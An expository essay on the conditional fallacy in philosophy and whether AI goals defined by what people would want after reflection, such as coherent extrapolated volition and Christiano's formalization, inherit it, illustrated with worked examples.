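# The Conditional Fallacy and AI Goals Defined by What People Would Want on Reflection

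## How a definition by hypothetical can go wrong

The conditional fallacy is the mistake of defining something through a hypothetical while overlooking that the hypothetical, if it came true, would change the thing being defined or the response to it. One definition through a hypothetical is "a thing is good for you if you would want it, were you fully informed." Philosophers have found the mistake in theories of knowledge, truth, moral rightness and personal good. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers have proposed goals for AI systems that are defined in the same way, such as doing what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for far longer.

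Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) give the example of a woman who wants to see a film but does not know when it starts. Looking up the times would be good for her, since she might otherwise miss the beginning. But if "good for her" means whatever she would want if she were fully informed, looking up the times is not good for her, because her fully informed self would already know them and have no wish to look them up.

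### The form of the definition and where it breaks

Definitions of this kind share a form:

P if and only if, were C to hold, R would hold.

In the cinema case, P is "looking up the times is good for her", C is "she is fully informed" and R is "she wants to look up the times". C is the antecedent, or "if" part, of the hypothetical. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, writes the link as "if and only if, and just because". The words "just because" mean that the hypothetical response explains P rather than merely accompanying it. Such a definition must hold in every possible case, so a single case where P holds without the hypothetical response, or the response without P, refutes it.

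A definition by hypothetical can go wrong because making C true can change whether P is true. Once the woman knows the times, looking them up is no longer good for her, so her informed version is right not to bother. We can't infer from her indifference whether looking them up would be good for someone who doesn't know them.

The definition that misses something good in the cinema case can also count something bad as good, as in an example from Gary Watson that Michael Smith made well known. A man loses a squash match and is so angry that, if he crosses the court to shake his opponent's hand, he will hit her. If he were fully rational, he wouldn't be angry, so he could shake hands safely and would want to. If what is good is what a fully rational version of him would want to do, then the furious man ought to cross the court, even though he would hit her.

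A definition can also go wrong because C changes or blocks R while P stays the same. Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* describes a Mrs. Prideful, who goes through a process that brings her into contact with someone far more rational than she is. This discovery deflates her so much that she loses all her ordinary motivations, including the motivation to eat when she is hungry. She still needs food as much as before, but the process has destroyed the desire that was supposed to be evidence of that need.

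An obvious remedy is to idealize the person less. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, compares a demanding condition (the person is fully informed and fully rational) with the milder one in Bernard Williams's theory of reasons, which requires only that she know the facts relevant to her choice and reason soundly from her existing motives. The milder condition handles the cinema example, because a woman who knows only that she doesn't have the film times, and that she will miss the film without them, can still want to look them up.

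Robertson then gives a case that challenges even this remedy. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from reasoning soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it also causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can reason soundly even once. Emma has strong reason to take the pill, but no version of her who reasons soundly would take it. Robertson calls the case contrived and leaves open whether it is a real counterexample. Still, while a smaller C handles the common cases, a problem remains wherever someone has a reason because of the defect that C removes.

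### Shope's diagnosis and its reach

*The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (Shope, 1978) gave the mistake its name. Shope thought that many of his contemporaries had made it and that nobody had yet described it clearly. His first formulation puts the cinema case in general terms. A philosopher makes the truth of a statement depend on a conditional of the form "if this were to occur, that would occur", but overlooks that the first event, if it occurred, would help to reverse whether the statement is true.

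Shope took most of his examples from the theory of knowledge, and accused Roderick Chisholm, Roderick Firth, Gilbert Harman, Keith Lehrer, Norman Malcolm and Michael Slote of committing the fallacy. He also found it in ethics, in John Rawls's definition of "good" and in certain accounts of prima facie obligations, the duties that bind a person unless something weightier overrides them. These philosophers shared few doctrines, but they wrote definitions in the same way, which is why the charge has since been so easy to apply elsewhere.

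The fallacy also arises in definitions of truth. Some philosophers hold that a statement is true if and only if people would believe it in ideal circumstances for inquiry. No rational person in ideal circumstances would believe the statement "circumstances are not ideal". The definition therefore makes the statement false, which implies that circumstances are always ideal. *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* examines a further argument by Alvin Plantinga that if circumstances are necessarily ideal, then every truth has a rational believer and there must be an omniscient being, a conclusion that few people who define truth by ideal inquiry intend.

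Robert Johnson applied the charge to theories of practical reasons in his 1999 paper "Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy". He describes the fallacy as an oversight that can take various forms, and Hyun adopts this description. Robertson says the philosopher overlooks a tension between the thing being defined and the antecedent and consequent of the conditional. This is broader than Shope's first formulation, because it covers both Mrs. Prideful, whose reason to eat survives, and the woman at the cinema, whose reason to look up the times does not.

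Johnson objected to the view that a person has a reason to do something only if she would feel some motivation to do it under improved conditions. His objection was that people have some reasons only because they are not in those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) finds it plausible that objections of this sort succeed against every version of the view that is not trivially true. This judgment concerns theories about what would motivate the improved person to act, and defenders of theories about what she would want for her actual self have a reply available.

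### A disposition that vanishes under test

The same fault appears in definitions that don't involve anyone's wishes. A disposition, such as solubility or fragility, is a readiness to respond in a certain way, and philosophers have long tied dispositions to hypotheticals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions links calling something soluble with saying that it would dissolve if someone put it into water. *Minkish dispositions* gives the same kind of analysis of a live wire, on which the wire is live at noon if and only if it would conduct electricity were a conductor to touch it at noon.

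A wire might be defined as live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. But a device attached to a live wire could detect any approaching conductor and cut the current at the instant of contact. The wire is live until someone tests it, yet the definition classes it as dead because no current would flow on contact. Philosophers call such a disposition "finkish", after C. B. Martin's name for the device. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) saw no way to rule such cases out, because anything can in principle cause anything, and so a test can cause the loss of what it tests for. He also described the reverse case, in which a thing lacks the disposition until the test supplies it. If a device switched on a dead wire at the first touch, the definition would count the wire as live all along.

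Lewis repaired the definition by adding to the antecedent. In the new hypothetical, the conductor touches the wire and whatever physical property makes the wire live lasts long enough to produce the response. This deals with the device but not with "masked" dispositions, as *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* points out. A glass in thick packing material is still fragile, and still has the structure that makes it so, yet it would not break if someone dropped it. Here P is unaffected, but the packing prevents R.

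Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006), in *The conditional fallacy*, trace the failure to the logic of the conditional. The ordinary counterfactual carries assumptions that make it poorly suited to stating what a disposition is, so they look instead to a conditional that drops some of them.

The assumption that does the damage is known as centering. If C already holds, then "were C to hold, R would hold" is true exactly when R is true, since the nearest situation in which C holds is the one at hand. Suppose also that the definition is correct in every possible situation, as a definition should be. Three steps follow:

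1. In the actual situation, P holds exactly when R holds in the nearest situation where C does.
2. In that nearest situation C holds, so by centering the definition shrinks to "P if and only if R".
3. Therefore P holds in the actual situation exactly when P holds in the nearest situation where C does.

In other words, the definition can be correct only if bringing about C would never change whether P is true. This holds for any R that concerns only what happens in the hypothetical situation. Replacing the informed woman's wish with a subtler response of that kind therefore wouldn't help, because being informed changes whether she has anything to gain from the timetable. In Mrs. Prideful's case, a different measure of her need for food might work, because the process doesn't change that need. Lewis's repair fits the same result, because he rewrote C so that it could no longer remove what makes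 P true.

### Why anyone idealizes

People sometimes want things out of ignorance, so defining a person's good as what she actually wants, though simpler, can give the wrong answer. Muehlhauser and Williamson describe a person who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. Satisfying her wish to drink it would be disastrous. The natural correction is to ask what she would want if she knew what was in the glass. This works for the bleach because learning about the contents doesn't change them.

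Moral philosophers have made this correction in several ways. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. A century later, Rawls took a person's good to be the plan of life he would choose if he knew all the relevant facts and reflected carefully on what it would be like to carry out each alternative. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's improved person is in effect advising the actual person, because he considers the actual person's situation rather than his own.

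A second reason to idealize comes from theories about groups. Some philosophers hold that right and wrong rest on agreement, and Harman took this to mean agreements people have actually reached. As Suikkanen observes, people have not agreed about abortion, so on Harman's view it would be neither right nor wrong. That seems unacceptable to most people, and most later theories of this kind appeal to what people would agree to in better conditions. In Nicholas Southwood's version, right and wrong depend on the common code everyone would agree to live by if they were all perfectly rational in deliberating together, which means being sincere, open to persuasion and always willing to talk before acting.

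Suikkanen argues that Southwood's definition commits the fallacy. Perfect deliberators never settle a disagreement by coercion, and they all know it. A rule against coercion would solve no problem they have, and it would make their code longer and harder to teach, so they would have reason to leave it out. The definition then implies that coercion is not wrong for the rest of us, who do coerce each other fairly often.

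Southwood has resisted this objection, most recently by arguing that it rests on a mistake about what moral principles are for. The objection does depend on how perfect the deliberators are, since they would have some use for the rule if they expected even occasional lapses. But the example shows that idealizing everybody at once can disturb much more than informing one cinema-goer, which changes a single evening. Making a whole society reasonable removes the problems for which it needed rules.

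Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish two ways of specifying the improved person, idealizing and extrapolating. Idealizing someone means supposing a version of her with certain perfections, for instance one who knows every logical truth and thinks infinitely fast, without explaining how she came to be like that. Extrapolating means starting from the actual person and asking what she would be like after particular changes or experiences. An extrapolated person need not be ideal in any respect, and she is relevant because of the path that leads to her from the actual person.

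Idealization and extrapolation expose a definition to the fallacy in different ways. An idealization can, at least on paper, add the film times to the woman's knowledge and change nothing else. An extrapolation has to include how she learns them, and learning them has side effects. For example, if she spends the evening gathering information, she misses the film. Over years of reflection with other people, far more could happen to change what she needs or what she says she wants. But extrapolation has the advantage that each step starts from someone recognizable, while a being of infinite speed and perfect logic may have little to do with the woman who wanted to see a film. Extrapolation also lets us choose a shorter or gentler course of reflection.

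Most of the AI proposals extrapolate from people's current views. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and a later proposal by Paul Christiano, would direct a machine by what people would want or conclude after a long period of improvement or deliberation. If C is "people have reflected at length" and R is "they conclude that the AI should do this", the result closely resembles the form that Shope criticized. Does an AI goal of this form inherit the fault? If it does, would that matter in practice? A single counterexample as remote as Emma's pill is enough to refute a philosopher's definition, whereas a machine has to act well in the situations it actually meets.

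## AI goals defined by what people would want after reflection

Anyone who builds a machine powerful enough to reshape the world has to decide what it should aim at. They could give it a list of things to value or tell it to do whatever people ask. The researchers who proposed idealized targets, meaning goals that depend on what people would want under improved conditions, thought both of these simpler options would end badly.

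### Why not a list, or a request?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued against giving an AI a list of commandments when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives, U1, U2, U3 and so on. If a programmer wrote ten commandments and somehow transferred rough copies of the first ten drives, the AI would act with no regard for U11 through U245, and might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky thinks even this is optimistic, because commandments make sense only to someone who already has human emotions. This last objection is weaker for present-day language models, which learn to interpret moral language from human writing, but the list would still omit the other drives.

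A longer list would have gaps too. The philosopher William Frankena listed several dozen things worth having for their own sake, starting with life, consciousness and activity. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, cites his list as an example of one that is still incomplete.

Requests go wrong for a different reason, which is that people ask for things in ignorance, like the person who reached for the bleach. Yudkowsky's own example is Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses wrongly that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky thinks that giving him box A wouldn't really help him, and describes the trouble in four ways:

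- Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A.
- He will look back and wish he had chosen box B.
- What he wanted all along was the box with the diamond.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition", as opposed to his decision. In the box example, all four descriptions favour box B, so it hardly matters which one a helper follows. In other cases, they can favour different actions. The woman in the cinema example wants all along to see the whole film, which is a reason to look up the times, but her fully informed self doesn't want to look them up. CEV relies mainly on the fourth description, what a better-informed person would choose.

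Another weakness of lists and requests is that both would fix the values of the people who happened to build the machine. Arbital's example is the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Letting the AI's values drift would be no safer, since not every change is an improvement. The Greeks also couldn't have solved the problem by asking the AI to predict what people would believe in a thousand years, because its own actions would affect the answer. Even if it did nothing, people might by then have altered their brains and ended up in accidental bliss. The designers therefore need a test for which changes count as progress. Advocates of CEV propose counting those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

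A procedure has an advantage over a list because it may find what its designers can't state. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a compromise. But they could agree on an AI that weighs the evidence by sound rules and works out the mass. In the same way, people with different values might agree on a question for an AI to answer, even though they expect different answers.

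The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person might reach different moral conclusions depending on how she reflects, while an electron has the same mass whichever careful method physicists use to measure it. Still, the argument works as long as people who can't agree on values would accept the procedure as fair, even if they wouldn't all reach the same conclusions.

Yudkowsky tests the proposal's fairness by imagining members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an American atheist in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They would do better to tell him not to trust his present judgment, to consult a wiser version of himself, and to include the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky says he would follow that advice himself. The example is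 persuasive only if the programmers doubt themselves, and he admits he doesn't know whether cautious projects with different values would still find something to fight over.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

CEV extends the treatment of Fred to all of humanity. The first four clauses of the definition describe how people are supposed to improve.

People would know more, which covers the diamond example but also cases that require much more learning. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would write different code depending on how his life went, and today's Fred might not recognize any of these later selves.

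They would also think faster, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. After another week of thought, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

Yudkowsky defines the AI's goals partly by what people would want if they were more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Becoming more the person he wishes he were changes Fred's motives as well as his information.

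Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wants to know what people would become together, rather than each alone in a padded cell, because they influence one another and some of that influence makes them kinder. This clause adds the most history to the antecedent. Telling Fred about the diamond changes one belief, whereas a society that has grown up farther together could differ from ours in its institutions, its dangers and what its members need from each other.

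The next two clauses deal with uncertainty and disagreement. The AI should act where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes cohere. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to decide how much a wish should count:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself. For example, someone might not want a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't.
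- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person's present self.

The banana example is a minor version of the cases Shope described, because granting the wish removes it. Yudkowsky responds by giving muddled wishes less influence. That helps when a person's wishes contradict each other, but it wouldn't detect the problem when an idealized person's wishes are consistent but suit a different situation from the actual person's.

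Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to stop something than to start it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though it might be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where wishes don't cohere, the AI should leave people alone. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

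The method for combining people's wishes could matter as much as the method for improving them. Arbital mentions Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which competing views bargain, and a note added there in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a danger in a version where a lottery makes one member dictator if the bargaining fails. For example, 1% of members might want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Even if every other dictator would bring about the best outcome, the expected value of the lottery for an ordinary member is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Ordinary members would do better to give the 1% everything they ask for, short of hell. Giving ordinary members more knowledge would not remove this problem. The note concludes that bargaining shouldn't start from such a lottery.

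The last two clauses apply people's wishes to the process itself. Volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means leaving out any desire that a person wouldn't want to count. The AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before working out what sort of AI his volition favours. Volition should also be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky takes to mean that the process can rewrite or replace itself.

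These clauses look circular, because the AI needs some account of what Fred wishes before it can ask how Fred wishes to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers have to supply a first account that is good enough for the AI to answer that question and then find a better account. He concedes that different starting accounts might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard.

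He therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", or starting process. It is meant to find out what people want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution, a legislative procedure or nothing at all. The first calculation need not settle the future. Yudkowsky writes of a "next round" in which humanity might, for instance, decide to give chimpanzees a say. Two days after drafting the essay, he had concluded that he had been confusing a starting process with a pleasant world to live in. He then moved his rules about coherence and influence out of the starting process, except where they might prove useful there.

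The idea of a starting process also explains why he extrapolates humanity's wishes together. An AI that gave each person their own extrapolated wish would lock in the programmers' rules for how those wishes interact, and no later vote could change them. If the wishes are extrapolated together, the result could still be a switch to extrapolating them individually.

Yudkowsky also wanted the attempt to fail safely. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer or shut itself down. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he worried that a good future might horrify any judge from the present, just as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

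Arbital's restatement changes the conditions in ways that bear on the fallacy. It defines the goal by what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, thought as fast as it does, and had complete self-knowledge and better self-control. These conditions improve people more than Yudkowsky's first clause suggests, but the short definition omits growing up together, so its antecedent includes less social history. Arbital also advises giving the first advanced AI a more limited task than CEV.

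### Christiano's formalization

The definition of CEV relies on phrases such as "knew more" and "grown up farther together", which nobody has turned into mathematics. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to define a goal of this general kind precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values through a procedure that would find them.

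*Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, together give the main steps:

1. Researchers collect detailed data about a real person. They then specify a virtual person mathematically, as the simplest system that would match the data.
2. They specify an environment in which this virtual person has enormous computing power and can make copies of himself.
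3. The virtual person spends a very long time, perhaps centuries, thinking about what is good.
4. He reports a utility function, U, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. The AI's goal is to maximize U.

Once researchers specify the person and the environment, the definition picks out a particular U, even if nobody ever runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it with defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is an exact definition even though n is hard to calculate. The hope is that a capable AI could at least approximate U.

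*Superintelligence 21* describes how an AI could act while it was still unsure. It would assign probabilities to possible worlds, and within each world to possible sets of values. It would then choose the action a with the highest expected value:

Expected value of a = Σ_w P(w | a) × Σ_U P(U | w) × U(w)

Here w is a way the world might turn out. An AI of this kind treats what people say as evidence about U. Tricking someone into calling its actions "friendly" would not help it, because a remark obtained by trickery is poor evidence. The AI also has a reason to keep learning about U, since a better estimate leads to better choices.

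The formalization handles improvement differently from CEV. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later forum exchange about the proposal, its originator separates two ideas in it. One is to define a person as the simplest model that fits the observed inputs and outputs, which he thinks newer methods have mostly replaced. The other, which he considers more important, is "explicit" extrapolation, or seeing what a person would actually do in a "favorable" environment. The designers give the virtual person time and tools and let him decide how to use them, so they don't have to define wisdom or choose which arguments he should hear.

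But the designers still have to choose the person and the environment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these seemingly technical choices are moral ones. For example, the designers must decide whether the virtual person should feel hunger. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes people care about others. The designers would also have to decide how long the person thinks, and small differences could grow over hundreds of years. The essay allows that the person's moral views might eventually settle, but considers this too uncertain to stake the future on. If they settled on a slightly wrong function, an AI that maximized it could produce a very different world from the one the right function would favour.

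Christiano wrote that he didn't think the formalization was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He did claim that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a "not terrible" goal, meaning one that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. Finding a fault in the definition is therefore compatible with much of what he said about it. The fault would have to be severe or fairly obvious to show that the goal doesn't meet the "not terrible" standard.

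Christiano went on to look for alternatives. In one, which *Superintelligence 21* quotes, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a man called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano presents this as an alternative to giving an AI goals at all. It still relies on a hypothetical, but one in which a person considers a single action at length instead of spending centuries on moral inquiry. A 2021 proposal, which passes decisions along a chain of people, also tries to keep the hypothetical closer to real life.

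### Bostrom and indirect normativity

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named these proposals "indirect normativity" and discussed them at length in *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano was already using Bostrom's term in 2012, before the book came out.

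Bostrom's book separates the problem of getting an AI to hold a set of values from the problem of choosing them. He discusses Christiano's formalization under the first problem, in chapter 12, as one way to give an AI a definition of value that it can learn more about. He discusses CEV under the second, in chapter 13. The same hypothetical can serve both purposes. A designer might use it because she believes that good values are whatever people would want on reflection, or because she needs something definite for the AI to learn and can't write down good values directly.

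Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gives CEV as an example of a first-best solution that may be very difficult to implement, and so looks for easier second-best ones. In the "Hail Mary" approach, the AI would adopt the values of another AI elsewhere in the universe. This avoids having to idealize human beings, but it relies on the values of a civilization we know nothing about.

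### The hypotheticals side by side

Each proposal directs the AI using a hypothetical, but "what people would want on reflection" can mean quite different questions. The table separates the choices a designer would have to make. The last column describes the general approach, which leaves more undecided because it is a family of proposals.

| | CEV (Yudkowsky) | Formalization (Christiano) | Indirect normativity in general (EA Forum) |
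|---|---|---|---|
| Who is idealized? | Everyone alive today; later rounds may include others | One virtual person; open whose data to use | Perhaps a rational agent; otherwise open |
| How? | More knowledge, faster thought, closer to their own ideals, longer growth together | Vast computing power, copies of himself and a long time to think; open how long and with what kind of body | Idealized conditions; open which |
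| What are they asked? | What code humanity would want to run | What his utility function is | What they would value |
| Which world is the question about? | Partly open: ours, or the one they have grown up into | Presumably the AI's world; open how much he knows about it | Open |
| When are the people sampled? | At the start; open how later rounds treat people the AI has changed | When researchers collect the data | Open |
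| What does the AI do with the answer? | Acts where wishes cohere, and may replace itself | Maximizes the function | Adopts the values |

The objection from the conditional fallacy depends mostly on the fourth and fifth rows. Southwood's perfect deliberators, for example, have no use for a rule against coercion. If the AI asked what rules they wanted for themselves, the answer could be dangerous for us, but if it asked what rules they wanted us to have, they could recommend one against coercion. In the diamond case, Yudkowsky clearly has the second kind of question in mind, because the informed Fred is choosing between the boxes in front of the actual Fred. He doesn't explicitly extend this to a humanity that has grown up farther together. Arbital's wording helps because it refers to what people would want the AI to do, and the AI is acting in our world.

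Another question is whether the imagined future should include the AI. Yudkowsky wants CEV to check whether anything done now threatens what people will later value. But CEV's output will be one of the main forces shaping that future. To predict what people will value, the AI would have to predict its own actions, which depend on what it predicts people will value. Yudkowsky calls this an "order-of-evaluation problem" and writes that he is still considering how to keep it from becoming an infinite recursion. Leaving the AI out of the prediction would remove the circularity, but the AI would then be guided by the wishes of people who had grown up in a world that its arrival prevents.

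The timing of the sample matters because an AI can change the people it is supposed to serve. Christiano's formalization fixes the person when researchers collect the data, so nothing the AI does afterwards can change whose reflection counts. CEV starts from people as they are, but it also depends on decisions that humanity has yet to make and allows for further rounds. This lets people correct early mistakes, but it also means that by the second round the AI may be consulting people whose wishes it has shaped.

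## The case that these goals commit the fallacy

No published paper seems to name the conditional fallacy and argue at length that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) or Christiano's formalization commits it. Muehlhauser and Williamson come closest, since they compare CEV with philosophers' theories of ideal advisors and use the cinema example. The case against the AI proposals is therefore reconstructed from philosophers' arguments about reasons, truth and moral agreement, which supply the logic and most of the examples. A critic has to show that these also apply to the AI proposals.

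### The argument in steps

1. An idealized target tells an AI to do whatever people would want, or would conclude it should do, after an idealization such as learning far more or deliberating for centuries.
2. The purpose of the target is to make the AI do right by actual people.
3. Idealization corrects people's mistakes, but it also changes other things, such as what they need, how they feel and which statements about them are true.
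4. In some choices that the AI will face, one of these other changes decides the verdict.
5. Actual people have not undergone the change, and in at least some of these choices the verdict is wrong for them.
6. Therefore the AI will sometimes do wrong by actual people, even if it predicts the verdict perfectly.

The second premise supplies the standard by which the argument calls a verdict wrong. A defender could deny that there is such a standard, because doing right by people just means doing what they would want after reflection. She would then have to accept that looking up the film times does the woman in the cinema example no good, and that the furious squash player ought to cross the court. Accepting this is awkward for anyone who was persuaded to idealize by the bleach example, which relies on the same kind of judgment about what is good for a person.

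The fourth premise matters most in practice. To support it, a critic has to find ordinary choices in which a side effect of idealization changes the verdict, because a case as remote as Emma's pill isn't enough. But a powerful AI might make the same kind of choice for millions of people, and it would repeat the mistake each time. Making the AI better at prediction wouldn't help, because it would only find the wrong verdict more reliably.

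### When idealization removes a need

Suppose people are curious about a question, and an AI that knows the answer can either tell them or leave them to work it out. Having the answer is worth 6 to them, however they get it. Working it out themselves adds 8, for the pleasure of discovery and what they learn along the way, but the effort subtracts 4. They therefore value working it out at 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 and being told at 6, so the AI should let them work it out. The numbers are invented, but many people feel this way about crosswords, and some about mathematics.

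Arbital's version of CEV supposes that people know everything the AI knows. They would then already know the answer to any question the AI could answer, so they would have nothing to discover. Working through the reasoning would still take effort, so they would rate it at 6 + 0 − 4 = 2, while still rating being told at 6.

| | Actual people | Idealized people |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the answer | 10 | 2 |
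| Being told the answer | 6 | 6 |

An AI that acts on the idealized ratings tells everyone the answer. Actual people then get something worth 6 to them when they could have had something worth 10. The idealized people's rating of 2 is right for someone who already knows the answer, so giving them still more information wouldn't change it.

Before idealization, working out the answer is worth 4 more than being told it, so the example works only if idealization reduces this difference by more than 4. It might not, because people who already know the answer could still enjoy working through it. If that enjoyment were worth 5 to them, they would rate working it out at 6 + 5 − 4 = 7 and being told at 6, so the AI would do the right thing.

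Puzzles are a small loss, but the same thing could happen to protections that people need because of their weaknesses. Arbital's idealized people also have complete self-knowledge and better self-control. They have no use for a cooling-off period before taking out a large loan, or for a second opinion on a decision made in anger. If the AI asked them what they wanted for themselves, they would have no reason to mention either. Actual people would then lose protections they need because their idealized versions don't need them.

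### When the inquiry changes how people feel

Suikkanen introduces the fallacy with an example from the philosopher Mark Johnston, a shy chameleon that is green when alone but blushes red whenever someone looks at it. If a thing's colour is whatever colour normal observers would see in good light, the chameleon counts as red even when it is alone and green. Asking people to reflect on what they want can similarly change what they want.

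Hyun's cases show how little reflection this may take. They are objections to Kate Manne's theory, which doesn't require anyone to become perfect. On her theory, a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her. The advisor is a human being who has all the relevant information and is as rational as a human can be. The advisor is also wise, well disposed towards her and good at getting through to her in particular.

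Ms. Introvert becomes lonely and sad if she goes too long without talking to anyone. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks, and more than one in a month makes her miserable. She hasn't spoken to anyone for a very long time and is starting to feel lonely when her best friend from high school comes to town. She knows that a visit would cheer her up, so she has an excellent reason to call. But if an ideal advisor first talked the matter through with her, that conversation would leave her too exhausted to want to call her friend. Manne's theory therefore implies that she has no reason to call.

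The other case is Mrs. Prideful, who would lose even the wish to eat if she met someone far more rational than she is. No actual person is that much more rational, so she leads an ordinary life. But talking with the advisor would take away her motivation to eat, so Manne's theory implies that she has no reason to eat when she is famished.

The conversation ends Ms. Introvert's loneliness, and Hyun points out that an honest advisor couldn't then cite it as a reason to call. Mrs. Prideful, by contrast, is as hungry as before and has only stopped caring. Manne answers some objections of this kind by considering shorter conversations, but Hyun stipulates that both women react at once.

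Hyun doesn't discuss AI, but each case can be adapted to a whole population. To adapt Ms. Introvert's case, imagine a country whose citizens have had little say in how it is run and badly want more. An AI works out what they would want after a simulated inquiry in which they debate every policy question for the equivalent of three hundred years. By the end, the simulated citizens are sick of debate and would gladly let the AI decide everything, so the AI stops consulting anyone. But the actual citizens have sat through none of these debates, and they want a say as much as ever.

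A case like Mrs. Prideful's would arise if people learned during the inquiry that machines reason far better than they do, and this demoralized them. If the virtual person in Christiano's formalization were demoralized in this way, he might assign the same value to every outcome. Every action would then have the same expected value, and the AI would have no reason to prefer a world where people eat to one where they starve. Learning that he was only hypothetical might affect him in the same way. In David Sobel's harsher version of the worry, a fully informed person judges that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

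Even if an AI predicted the inquiry's result without running it, the problem would remain, because a correct prediction of what people would want after three hundred years of debate would include the debate's effects on them.

The cases of Ms. Introvert and Mrs. Prideful matter even though hardly anyone is like them, because a long inquiry puts everybody through the same experience. If it wearies nearly all of them, their wish to stop being consulted will be nearly unanimous, and under CEV, agreement is a reason to act. CEV's rules about coherence would probably stop Ms. Introvert from affecting the result if only one person in a thousand were like her, but they wouldn't filter out a wish that nearly everyone shares. Yudkowsky's instruction to shut down if people's wishes prove chaotic wouldn't help either, because such a widely shared wish isn't chaotic.

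Nobody has deliberated for three hundred years, so there is no direct evidence of how it would affect people. They might come to enjoy it. But people who have had plenty of something usually want less of it, and Ms. Introvert is an exaggerated case of this, so the objection doesn't require an unusual psychology.

### When the verdict is about the idealization itself

Some statements become true just because the idealization happens. For example, "people have thought hard about this" becomes true when a population that had barely considered a question spends centuries on it. In 1982 Alvin Plantinga used a statement of this kind to argue that anyone who defines truth as what people would believe in ideal conditions should be a theist. Later critics used the same reasoning to argue against the definition itself. The derivation below is a plain version of the one in Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno's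 *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*. Let Q be the statement "conditions for inquiry are ideal".

1. Assume the definition. Necessarily, a statement is true if and only if people would believe it, were conditions ideal.
2. Apply the definition to Q. Necessarily, Q is true if and only if people would believe Q, were Q true.
3. Take any possible situation in which Q is true. By step 2, people there would believe Q, were Q true. Q is true there, so they do believe it.
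4. So, necessarily, if Q is true then people believe Q.
5. What holds in every possible situation where Q is true also holds in the nearest one. So people would believe Q, were Q true.
6. By step 2, that is all it takes for Q to be true. So Q is true.
7. Nothing in steps 1 to 6 relied on how things happen to be in our own situation. So Q is necessarily true.

Conditions for human inquiry are not ideal, so the critics conclude that something must be wrong with the definition.

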